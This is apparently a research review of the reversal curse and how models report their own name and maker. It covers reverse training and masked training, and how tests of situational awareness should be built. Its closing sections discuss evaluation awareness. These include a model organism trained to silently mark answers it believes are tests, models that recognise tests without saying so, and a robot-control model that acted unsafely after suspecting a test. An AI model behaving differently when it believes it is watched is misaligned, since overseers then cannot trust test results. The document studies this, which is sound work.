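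Where the model stores its preferences may explain the delay. The later version stored them in earlier layers, where the researchers suspect that existing machinery for putting things into words could reach them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model, its reports became much more accurate. A model can fail two-hop questions for a similar reason, when it finds a fact too late in the network to use it.

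These results suggest that a model can draw on stored knowledge to report on itself without having stored the report as a sentence. I doubt that this helps a model report its name or maker. A preference about washing machines affects the model's choices, so those choices and its report can come from the same source, but very little that Pangolin does depends on who made it.

### "Me" as a role in a conversation

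A model might be able to read from its current state which messages in a conversation are its own. Of the 25 models in Li and colleagues' study of message roles, 13 represented their own messages distinctively, and these included all seven that recognised their own messages. If the two abilities were unrelated, this would happen by chance about four times in a thousand.

To find this internal mark, the researchers measured the distances D between a model's representations of the same text in the three roles. For the assistant message, they calculated

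R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

A small R means that the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. The same ratio was also calculated for the other two roles. A layer counted as carrying the mark if the assistant's ratio was the smallest of the three for at least 80% of the test texts.

They then edited the mark in six of the seven models that recognised their messages. For an assistant message, they replaced the activity along eight directions in each layer with the activity from the user version of the same text. The models then answered "you" at most 7% of the time when asked who had written the message. The opposite edit made the models claim some user messages as their own, though the size of this effect varied widely. Neither edit stopped the models from reporting the last number in the message,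 so the edits had not simply damaged their ability to read it.

The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen a secret number. The model had to wait for a guess if it had written that message, and make a guess if the user had. In the models that could play the game, editing the mark could change whether they waited or guessed.

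In this study, "me" means the assistant's side of the conversation. The researchers supplied the texts, so a model that answered "you" had not generated the message. The mark can also depend on small details of formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When the model had to answer immediately, leaving out this block lowered its rate of answering "you" from 79% to 10%.

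None of this requires the model to know its name. The template labels a message "assistant" whether the model is Qwen or Pangolin, and the researchers didn't ask the models what they were called or who had made them. A model could recognise every message it had sent and still show identity confusion, because nothing in the mark links the assistant role to a maker.

### Knowing an answer and saying that one knows it

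A model asked "Do you know who wrote this novel?" could answer this question about itself by trying to recall the author. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers to such questions match what they can recall in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked general-knowledge questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether the model knew the answers. Keeping the conversations separate stopped a model from defending an answer it had just given.

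A simple count of matches would be misleading. A model that gets 90% of the questions right can score 90% by always saying that it knows. So Park and colleagues use a measure from psychology,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

where h is how often the model says it knows when its answer is right, f is how often it says so when its answer is wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means that its claims to know carry no information, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate. The values of h and f in the table follow from the other rates they report.

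| Model | Answers correct | h | f | Correct after saying it did not know | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 54% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 33% | 0.29 |

GPT 5.2 claimed to know the answer to 77% of the questions it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious, but it correctly answered 82% of the questions it had said it didn't know the answer to, compared with 93% of all questions, so its denials were only a weak sign of ignorance. Training Qwen2.5 3B on both kinds of question together raised its d′ to 1.02, so its earlier low score was not a fixed limit.

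Even a good score wouldn't show that a model had searched its memory for the answer, because the model might be judging how familiar the question seems instead. According to *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), much of the variation in models' stated confidence comes from whether the question is about a famous or an obscure subject. Among obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident when they knew the particular fact, but that difference explained only about 2% of the variation.

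Consistent mistakes can also look like knowledge. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to signal whether it knows an answer. On 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, the signal was stronger when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. A model may also have little information about its chance of being right that other models lack. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that, on ordinary sets of factual questions, another model's internal activity usually predicted whether a model's answer was correct about as well as the model's own activity did.

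If a model's claim to know something is based on familiarity, the claim could be wrong when the model can recall the fact in only one direction. A model that had read about Latent AI and Pangolin only in sentences that put the company first would find both names familiar, so it might say that it knows who makes Pangolin and then fail to name the company. This is a prediction, but it is a reason not to substitute "Do you know who made you?" for "Who made you?"

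## Can training remove the asymmetry?

Training can get a model to answer reverse queries, but the methods that work seem to teach it each fact a second time. The most direct way is to state the fact in both orders. When Zhu and colleagues did this with the jobs of their invented people, the gap between forward and reverse questions almost disappeared. A developer could do the same for a few facts about its own chatbot, but nobody can rewrite trillions of words of pretraining text by hand, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to get the same effect.

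### Reading the text backwards

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The model still predicts the next token from left to right in both versions. If the order of all the words is reversed, "Pangolin was made by Latent AI" becomes "AI Latent by made was Pangolin". If names stay intact, it becomes "Latent AI by made was Pangolin", which trains the model to predict the chatbot's name from the company's. The researchers compare backward text to a second language and expect facts learned in one language to carry over to the other.

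They first tested this on pairs of invented code names. They trained a model on every fact forwards and half of the facts in reverse, then tested it on the remaining reversals.

| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary and reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary and reversed with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

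A model that has learned "AI Latent" still has to put the name back in order before it can answer, which probably explains the poor scores in the middle row. Another version cuts the text into random chunks and reverses their order. It doesn't need software to find the names, and it also scored 100% when the chunks could be as long as the longest names.

Reverse training with intact names also worked on the hundred thousand invented biographies. Given all six facts about a person, the model produced the full name 99% of the time, up from 0% after ordinary training. With three facts it did so 87.8% of the time, and with only a date of birth it never did. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the facts, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. A model trained on long documents about Pangolin might recognise it from a full specification but not from the single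 fact that the chatbot answers in German.

The effect of training on reversed text also depends on which strings of words are kept in their original order. Golovneva and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments. When the training text put the name first, keeping names whole raised the model's score for recalling a name from its description from 0% to 89.7%. When the description came first, the model had to recall a whole description from a name, and keeping names whole raised its score only from 4% to 6%. Reversing the text in random chunks, which could hold much of a description, raised the score to 70%.

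The gains were much smaller for real facts learned in pretraining. The researchers trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in both directions, and another on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, which took the same amount of computation. When given a celebrity's parent and asked to name the celebrity, the first model gave the right name within ten attempts 10.4% of the time and the second 3.9%. The first also did slightly worse on standard benchmarks, averaging 47.6% against 49.4%. Because finding names in text is slow, the researchers kept them intact in only 5% of the reversed text. Doing so in more of it might have improved the results.

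### The wife of Alice's husband

Another remedy adds uninformative sentences to the training data. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* adds statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". The training data does not include the reverse statement, "Bob's wife is Alice".

A table of scores for one couple shows why this could help. Each score measures how strongly one name points to another. The marriage requires a score of 1 from Alice to Bob, and the added sentences require each name to point to itself. The data doesn't determine x, the score from Bob to Alice.

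| | To Alice | To Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | 1 | 1 |
| From Bob | x | 1 |

When a network's weights are the product of two trained matrices, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. This is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is lower when the rows repeat one another. For this table it is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

which is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1. Training therefore fills in the missing link from Bob to Alice. Without the added sentences, the two scores from a name to itself can be zero. The norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so Bob doesn't point to Alice. The actual proof, for a one-layer transformer, also gives the relations their own scores and assumes that "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites.

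The researchers then finetuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on 100 invented couples. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, so they had to replace it with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each marriage six times. The model then named Bob's wife about 50% of the time, but almost never did when trained only on the marriages. Its success rate was 55% with the best weight decay setting and 12% with the weakest weight decay. Kim and colleagues had also needed strong weight decay before their models could fill in missing parents.

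The added sentences also teach a shortcut. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the answer is the name that follows "wife of", so a model can learn to copy that name and answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. Early in training, the model made this error nearly every time. The rate then fell to about 10% before slowly rising again, reaching about 60% with the plain sentences.

Accuracy also fell with longer names, from close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers to 10% when they were three-token numbers. Many chatbots have names at least that long. The method also assumes that each person has one spouse. Likewise, "The chatbot made by Pangolin's maker is Pangolin" is accurate only while Latent AI has a single chatbot.

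### Hiding words anywhere in the text

Masked training, which diffusion language models use, hides words at random, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. A sentence such as "Latent AI makes Pangolin" sometimes appears as "___ makes Pangolin", so the model is trained to predict the company's name from the chatbot's, even though the company always comes first in the text.

That alone doesn't explain why the model can answer a reverse question, in which the gap comes after Pangolin. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* gives an explanation for a one-layer model. The score for answer A in a gap is a sum over the visible words w:

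score(A) = Σ α(w) Y(A, w)

Here Y(A, w) is how strongly the word w supports the answer A, and α(w) is how much the gap attends to w. In most current models, a word's position affects α but not Y. Training on "___ makes Pangolin" raises Y(Latent AI, Pangolin), and the same value applies to the reverse question, so the training helps there too as long as the gap still attends to "Pangolin" when that word comes before it.

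The researchers tested this by changing how one-layer models represent position. In sequences of ten tokens, all three masked models learned the trained order almost perfectly. In the reverse order, the model in which position also affected Y scored 11.5%. The model with rotary encoding, the usual method in large models, scored 43.1%, and the model with ALiBi, which only adds a fixed penalty for distance, scored 99.8%. An ordinary next-token model scored zero.

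Larger models showed the same advantage. After training on parents and children in one order, the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream answered 44 to 54% of reverse questions, while three ordinary models answered at most 16%. One of the three, Qwen 3.5 4B, is a reasoning model, but it had only 32 tokens for its answer, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do with room to reason. The proofs cover only one layer and explain why some transfer should happen, but not how much.

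The advantage can disappear with a different relation. *DiffER* trained LLaDA on companies and their chief executives, always giving the company first, and then asked about each fact in four ways. It also tried a version of the training that hid whole names instead of parts of them, added some facts in reverse, and taught the model to name inverse relations.

| Question | Ordinary diffusion training | With the changes |
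|---|---|---|
| Who is the company's CEO? | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| Whose company is it? | 77.8% | 83.2% |
| What is this person CEO of? | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| What is this person's company? | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The researchers' method left the reverse scores close to zero, although they describe it as effective. It did reduce mistakes such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn, which arise when a diffusion model fills in a name piece by piece.

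The second stage of training may partly explain the low reverse scores for companies and executives. It used questions and answers and hid only the answers, so the model practised naming the executive from the company but not the company from the executive. The same procedure gave much higher reverse scores for parents and children, but these depended heavily on wording. The score was 46.7% for "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% for "Whose parent is B?", although both questions have the same answer.

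### One fact or two entries?

A model that answers in both directions may have stored the fact as one piece of knowledge or learned two separate answers. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tried to distinguish these possibilities in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They showed models many facts in both orders, to teach them that such facts are reversible, but showed the test facts in only one order.

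One study compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of masking. The first was masked training as used for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. The second kept an ordinary left-to-right model but placed a copy of each fact, with a gap in it, before the complete fact. Such a model reads "___ makes Pangolin" and then learns to predict "Latent AI makes Pangolin", so it has already seen "Pangolin" when it has to produce "Latent AI". Models trained only on next-token prediction scored near zero on the reverse questions.

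| Facts | BERT-style masking | Next-token training with gaps | Either method, if the first item is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers still hid the relation and the second item, but never the item that came first in the trained order. The models could see both items in each fact but never learned to answer the reverse question, so reading in both directions was not enough. Training also had to make the model produce the name that the reverse question asks for. With BERT-style masking, even that didn't work reliably, and the model consistently succeeded on the symbols only if training hid both items. The scores for celebrities and nonsense words don't show which kind of masking is better, because the first column comes from BERT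 and the second from Gemma 3 4B, a much larger and newer model.

The researchers then recorded the activity in the successful models' feed-forward layers just before the model answered, and measured the distance between the activity for a fact and for its reverse. If the model treated the two as one fact, their activity should have been closer together than the activity for unrelated facts. The two were far apart, and in the BERT-style models the reverse was about as distant as an unrelated fact.

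Even if a model's internal states for a fact and its reversal are far apart, the same operation could connect them for every fact. The researchers tested this by subtracting the activity for each reversed fact from the activity for the original, and doing the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, to tell the two sets of differences apart. For the model trained with gaps, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the BERT-style models, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same item. The researchers conclude that models trained with either method store the two directions as separate entries.

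A linear probe can find only linear patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that a more complicated rule could still connect the entries. The timing of the measurement is another weakness, because a model about to write "Latent AI" has to be in a different state from one about to write "Pangolin", even if it got both names from the same place. The researchers also didn't try the more direct test of changing one entry to see whether the other changed with it.

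Although the theory of diffusion models explains reversal by shared storage, it is compatible with this account, because a model that can answer in both directions has still learned two numbers, one for each direction. The trained sentence and the reverse question share Y(Latent AI, Pangolin), which leads from the chatbot to the company regardless of word order. Getting from the company to the chatbot uses a different number, Y(Pangolin, Latent AI). Masked training raises both because it sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other.

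### Leaving storage alone

A developer can also change the model's context without changing the stored fact. The simplest way is to put the fact in the system prompt, since even GPT-3 could reverse almost any fact in its prompt.

Retrieval does this on demand. A program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A search for "Latent AI" finds "Pangolin was made by Latent AI" whichever name comes first. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend retrieval for reverse questions. It works less well for "Who made you?", because the question contains no name to search for, so the model or the program around it must first supply the name "Pangolin".

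Written reasoning can turn a reverse question into forward ones. A model asked which chatbot Latent AI makes could list the chatbots it knows and recall the maker of each. This works only if the list includes the right name, and the model might leave out a new chatbot. A model that knows it is Pangolin can add itself to the list.

An index can sometimes replace the list. GPT-4, for example, used verse numbers to find the Bible verse before a given one. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents so that models can search them in the same way. A company's numbered list of its models might let a chatbot find its predecessor, but would not help it name its maker.

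Reasoning helps most where immediate recall is weakest. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 20 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11 on facts from popular ones. Without reasoning, Gemini could recall only 63% of the rarer facts it held, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Facts about a newly released chatbot are likely to be rare, so reasoning may be especially useful for recalling them.

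However, learning to reason in writing doesn't improve a model's immediate answers. Allen-Zhu and Li assigned each university subject an invented luckiness score and trained models to say which of two people had studied the luckier subject. Half the training examples named both subjects before the answer. The model was right 99.6% of the time when it wrote the subjects down first, but only 55% of the time when it answered at once. Guessing would have scored about 50%.

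### What Latent AI would have to write

None of these studies tested its remedy on a real model's own name or developer, so any plan for Pangolin is a prediction from experiments on couples, companies and invented celebrities. To pass all six tests in the opening table without a system prompt or written reasoning, Latent AI's chatbot would probably need six kinds of training text.

| Way of asking | Text to write | Precaution |
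|---|---|---|
| From name to fact | "Pangolin answers in German" | Use many different wordings |
| From fact to name | "The chatbot that answers everything in German is Pangolin" | Make sure the model has to predict the name |
| From developer to model | "Latent AI makes Pangolin" | Include other companies and their chatbots |
| From "you" to fact | A user asks "Who made you?" and the assistant answers "Latent AI" | Include questions about who made other models |
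| From observed behaviour to name | A user shows some replies and the assistant names the chatbot that wrote them | Include replies by other chatbots |
| By action | German replies to English questions | Don't rely on descriptions of the habit |

The precaution about predicting the name is easy to overlook. If a name appears only in users' questions, the model usually never has to produce it. The same problem limited what models could report about hidden cues.

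Reverse training could generate the second kind of text from the first, but it wouldn't help much where the text calls the assistant "you". Reversing the exchange about who made the assistant gives "Latent AI you made Who", in which the company's name is followed by "you" rather than "Pangolin".

Latent AI should also add "Who are you?" with the answer "Pangolin", but it would still need to write a separate "you" example for each fact. Otherwise the model would have to combine two newly learned facts, one linking "you" to Pangolin and one about Pangolin, and models did no better than chance at this without written reasoning. Each fact therefore needs text that starts with the name, text that ends with the name and text that starts with "you", so ten facts would take thirty sets of examples, each in many wordings. A system prompt could state the same ten facts in a few lines, but it would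 only help users whose software includes it.

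## How should a test of situational awareness allow for this?

An outside tester usually can't see what training text Latent AI wrote, so the tester doesn't know which questions Pangolin was trained on. The tester can then easily conclude, wrongly, from one wrong answer that the model lacks a fact, or from one right answer that it will use the fact.

Mistaking a wrong answer for ignorance can make a model look safer than it is. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because it did poorly on tests of situational awareness. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged the results to be moderate evidence that models don't reliably do the specific things tested, but only weak evidence that they lack the situational awareness that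 would matter in real use.

A right answer can mislead too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) because it has memorised the questions, and may describe its own behaviour by repeating wording it has learned. Models also recited Pangolin's description much more readily than they acted on it.

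Calderon and colleagues use two rules for Wikipedia facts that help separate these cases. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it in at least one of two prompts that closely resemble its source. They count it as known only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction. A single success therefore shows that the model isn't ignorant of the fact, but failing any one of the four questions shows that it can't recall the fact reliably. Neither rule covers whether the model acts on the fact, which needs a separate test.

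### Seventy-two scores for one fact

A fuller test would ask about the same fact under several conditions and compare the scores.

| What to vary | Versions | What a difference could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | "Who made Pangolin?" or "Which chatbot did Latent AI make?" | The model can recall the fact from only one end |
| Name or "you" | The questions above, or "Who made you?" and "What connection do you have with Latent AI?" | The model doesn't connect the name with itself, or has memorised a reply |
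| Answer format | Free answer or four options | The model can pick out an answer that it can't recall |
| System prompt | None, or one that states the fact | The model is reading the fact, not remembering it |
| Written reasoning | Off or on | The model needs intermediate steps |
| Use | A question, or a task that depends on the fact | The model can state the fact but doesn't apply it |

A suitable task might be for the model to write a bug report about itself and address it to the company responsible. The prompt must not name the company.

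The four questions, asked in two formats, with and without a system prompt and with and without reasoning, give 32 scores. The task has no multiple-choice version, so it adds only four scores. Each of these 36 scores also needs a control, which brings the total to 72. With five wordings and eight answers to each, the test requires 2,880 answers. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of testing a frontier model on all their facts, about 344,000 answers, at roughly $500. At that rate, testing one fact would cost about $4, though the bug reports would raise the cost because they would be longer than the answers in that study.

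The controls show how often the model gives the same answer when that answer is wrong. Suppose a rival company, Northgate, makes a chatbot called Heron. If the model says Latent AI made Heron, it may be making Tülu 3's mistake of naming its own maker when asked about other companies' models. The tester should also ask which chatbot was made by "Lateen AI", a company that doesn't exist. If the model still answers "Pangolin", that name may be its default guess.

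The invented name should look like the real one. *NAMESAKES* (2026) did this for image generators, pairing each of 1,269 real names with a made-up name of similar spelling to separate a model's memory of a person from its response to how the name looks.

Multiple-choice scores need some care, because a list of options lets a model start from whichever name it learned first. The position of the right answer can also affect scores. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models and found that their successes often clustered by which answer was correct, such as "Yes" or "No". The pattern was stronger when the scoring used the options' letters instead of their text, so testers should shuffle the options and score answers by their text.

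A tester who doesn't know which name came first in training can still measure the difference between the two directions, but can't be sure that word order caused it.

### Answers that a model never gives

A model may hold a fact but almost never produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small open models about 1,700 questions, such as who manufactures a product or who is married to someone. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. Their measure of knowledge is

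K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

If one right answer outscores 15 of 20 wrong ones, K is 0.75. The score can come from the probability the model gives to each answer, or from a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The classifier found 40% more knowledge on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts.

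This classifier learned from other questions of the same four kinds, so it may have picked up something about what a plausible answer looks like. The result is still a good reason to examine probabilities, where the developer makes them available, as well as sampled answers.

For Pangolin, the simplest test compares the probability of "Pangolin" after the question about Latent AI with its probability after the same question about Lateen AI. The answer is the same in both cases, so the length of the name can't bias the comparison. If the probability is no higher for Latent AI, the real company, the model shows no sign of connecting the company's name to Pangolin's when asked in that direction.

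### Two versions of Pangolin

Suppose Latent AI has trained two versions of Pangolin on text that always puts the chatbot's name before the company's. The table gives invented scores for free answers, with no system prompt and no written reasoning. Each score is a percentage of 40 answers, with the control in brackets.

| Question or task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Who made Pangolin? | 90 (40) | 60 (5) |
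| Which chatbot did Latent AI make? | 10 (5) | 50 (10) |
| Who made you? | 95 (60) | 45 (5) |
| What connection do you have with Latent AI? | 50 (45) | 45 (5) |
| Address a bug report about yourself | 5 (5) | 50 (5) |
| **Average** | **50 (31)** | **50 (6)** |

The controls for the first two rows are the questions about Heron and Lateen AI. As the control for "Who made you?", the tester asks who made an unnamed chatbot that the user's neighbour prefers. For the other two controls, the tester asks about the model's connection with Northgate and requests a bug report about Heron.

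With these training texts, "Who made Pangolin?" is the forward query. The forward-reverse gap is 90 − 10 = 80 points for Version A and 60 − 50 = 10 points for Version B. Subtracting each control first gives

- Version A: (90 − 40) − (10 − 5) = 45 points
- Version B: (60 − 5) − (50 − 10) = 15 points

Both versions average 50%, but their scores reflect different knowledge. Version A has mostly learned to say "Latent AI" when someone asks who made a chatbot. It can rarely name Pangolin when given the company, and it uses the fact in the bug report no more often than expected from the control. Version B is less reliable on the obvious questions but can use the fact in every way tested. It beats the controls by an average of 44 points, compared with 19 for Version A.

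A tester who asked only "Who made you?" would prefer Version A, which scores 95% to Version B's 45%. Pass marks don't help much either. Each version scores above 50% on at least one question but not on all of them, so both would pass if the rule required one success and fail if it required success on every question.

Small differences in such a grid mean little. For two scores p and q, each from n independent answers, the standard error of the difference is

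√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

For 60% and 50% with 40 answers each, this is about 11 points, so chance could easily explain Version B's raw gap of 10 but not Version A's gap of 80. The true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because eight answers to the same wording tend to be similar.

Luo and colleagues stress that real models with similar totals can also succeed on different questions. They discuss two models whose totals differed by only 14 out of 5,761. But testers still average unlike tasks. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test of whether models recognise their stage of development. The test has two settings, one based on inputs and the other on logs, and combines accuracy in both into a single score.

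### Recognising a test from its content

A model's knowledge about tests can also work in only one direction. A model might explain what a benchmark contains when given its name, but fail to recognise one of its questions. It might also see that a question comes from a test without knowing which one. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell testing from ordinary use.

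The cues models use to tell evaluation from deployment seem to change with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied six models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They showed each model 200 prompts from an existing situational awareness test, then 100 school maths problems from the benchmark GSM8K and 100 messages from real users. They asked the models whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment, and why. Another language model sorted the explanations.

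In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the format of the prompt or artificial details such as made-up websites. In models with around 12 billion parameters, about 60% did, and about 35% came from recognising a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was meant to measure.

The models' stated reasons may not be what led to their answers, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the choice of "Evaluation" over "Deployment" in two of the models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. This fits the explanations, but the prompts for this part were chosen because they contained formatting and artificial details, so the results could not show much about other clues. All six models are also far smaller than current frontier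 systems.

A model that relies on format might classify any multiple-choice question as an evaluation, even one from a student revising for an exam. Testers need to include questions like the student's among their examples of ordinary use to tell whether the model recognises evaluations or only the multiple-choice format.

Frontier models are good at telling evaluations from ordinary use when asked directly, but the wording of the question matters a great deal. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts of both kinds. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary transcript. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

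On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts as evaluations when asked about the likely motive for the conversation, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked where the conversation came from. The two questions aren't quite equivalent, since both benchmarks use realistic work and a test can contain a practical task. But a tester who had asked only about motive would have concluded that GPT-5.4 saw almost none of the transcripts as tests. Li and colleagues tried 20 questions, and none was among the best for all six models they compared.

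Li and colleagues also found that the verdict depended partly on which model wrote the transcript. All six models judged Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts to be the most like ordinary use. If the ordinary transcripts come from Claude and the evaluations from GPT, a model could therefore score well by responding to style. They recommend taking ordinary transcripts from models in the same family as the one being tested.

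### The X100 and its section sign

A November 2026 experiment comes closest to testing what a model knows about how it recognises evaluations and how it behaves in them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues finetuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company called Guild AI. In the documents, Guild AI's X100 models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to use the sign without discussing evaluations in its written reasoning.

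The researchers then counted how often the sign appeared under different system prompts.

| Source of the prompts | No system prompt | "You are an X100" | X100, and this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 60.6% | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment, simulated workplaces | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
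| WildChat, real conversations | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The column headings paraphrase the system prompts. In a fourth condition, the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation, and the rate fell below 1% on every reported set of prompts, including MMLU.

Without a system prompt, the model scored zero on both HarmBench and the simulated workplaces, but probably for different reasons. On HarmBench, the sign appeared 94.3% of the time once the prompt identified the conversation as an evaluation, so the model could follow the rule there but had not treated the requests as a test. In the workplaces, the same statement made almost no difference, so failure to recognise a test can't be the whole explanation. Donnelly and colleagues note that the workplace tasks involve using tools and look very different from the training prompts.

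The model also followed the rule on most exam questions without being told that it was an X100. This is weaker evidence of self-location than it would otherwise be, because the later training included benchmark answers with the sign and ordinary conversations without it. The finished model had therefore been trained on examples of the behaviour as well as on documents describing it. We can't tell from the table how well it would have followed the rule after training on the documents alone.

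Donnelly and colleagues also asked the model 26 questions about the rule, with and without the X100 name in the system prompt. Its answers showed that it could describe the behaviour. Someone relying on those answers would expect the sign on every evaluation, and would be wrong about most of the safety tests.

### Recognition that goes unmentioned

Models can often identify an evaluation when asked but say nothing about it otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute therefore measures recognition when asked and spontaneous mentions separately. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases with reasoning, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling tests from real use when asked. The contrast is sharper in later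 work by the institute, cited by Donnelly and colleagues. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rate of identifying evaluations when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

Souly and colleagues also used a control that separates the task from its setting. They took ordinary coding tasks from real use and had models do the same kind of work in a simulated environment. When shown a real and a simulated transcript, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models did better when the simulation contained an opportunity to sabotage safety research, so they seem to have recognised the unusual task more than the artificial setting.

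Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap inside six open models. They derived an internal direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated an honesty test from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test gave no sign that it had noticed it was being tested. The test prompts and the real conversations also differ in subject and style, so part of the internal signal may reflect that. Even so, a model's failure to mention a test is clearly poor evidence that it doesn't know it is being tested, as one developer acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

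Noticing a test also doesn't determine what the model does next. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether models controlling simulated robots avoid dangerous actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both suspicion and care. In one episode, a model described its environment as a simulated evaluation and considered that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct response, but poured it anyway.

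### Both directions for the same benchmark

None of these studies asked a model both what a named benchmark contains and which benchmark a given question comes from. An appendix to *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) comes fairly close with public data tables. GPT-4o reproduced the contents of one table, while Qwen2.5-32B named and described another but could not complete its column names. However, the example includes the file name "adult.csv", so Qwen may have read the name there.

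A direct comparison would need controls for both the name and the format.

| What the model sees | What it must supply | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark's name | A description of its questions | An invented benchmark with a similar name |
| A question from the benchmark | The benchmark's name | A new question in the same format |
| The same question | Whether it comes from a test | A similar question from a real user |

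If a model asked which benchmark a question comes from answers "MMLU" as often for new questions in the same format as for real ones, it is recognising the format. If it does so only for the real ones, it has probably memorised them. Papers tend to name a benchmark before giving examples, so the reversal curse predicts that a model should find it easier to describe MMLU than to name it from a question. For safety, whether a model recognises a question as part of a test matters more than whether it can name the benchmark, because a model that has never heard of a benchmark could still recognise its questions as a test and answer them differently.
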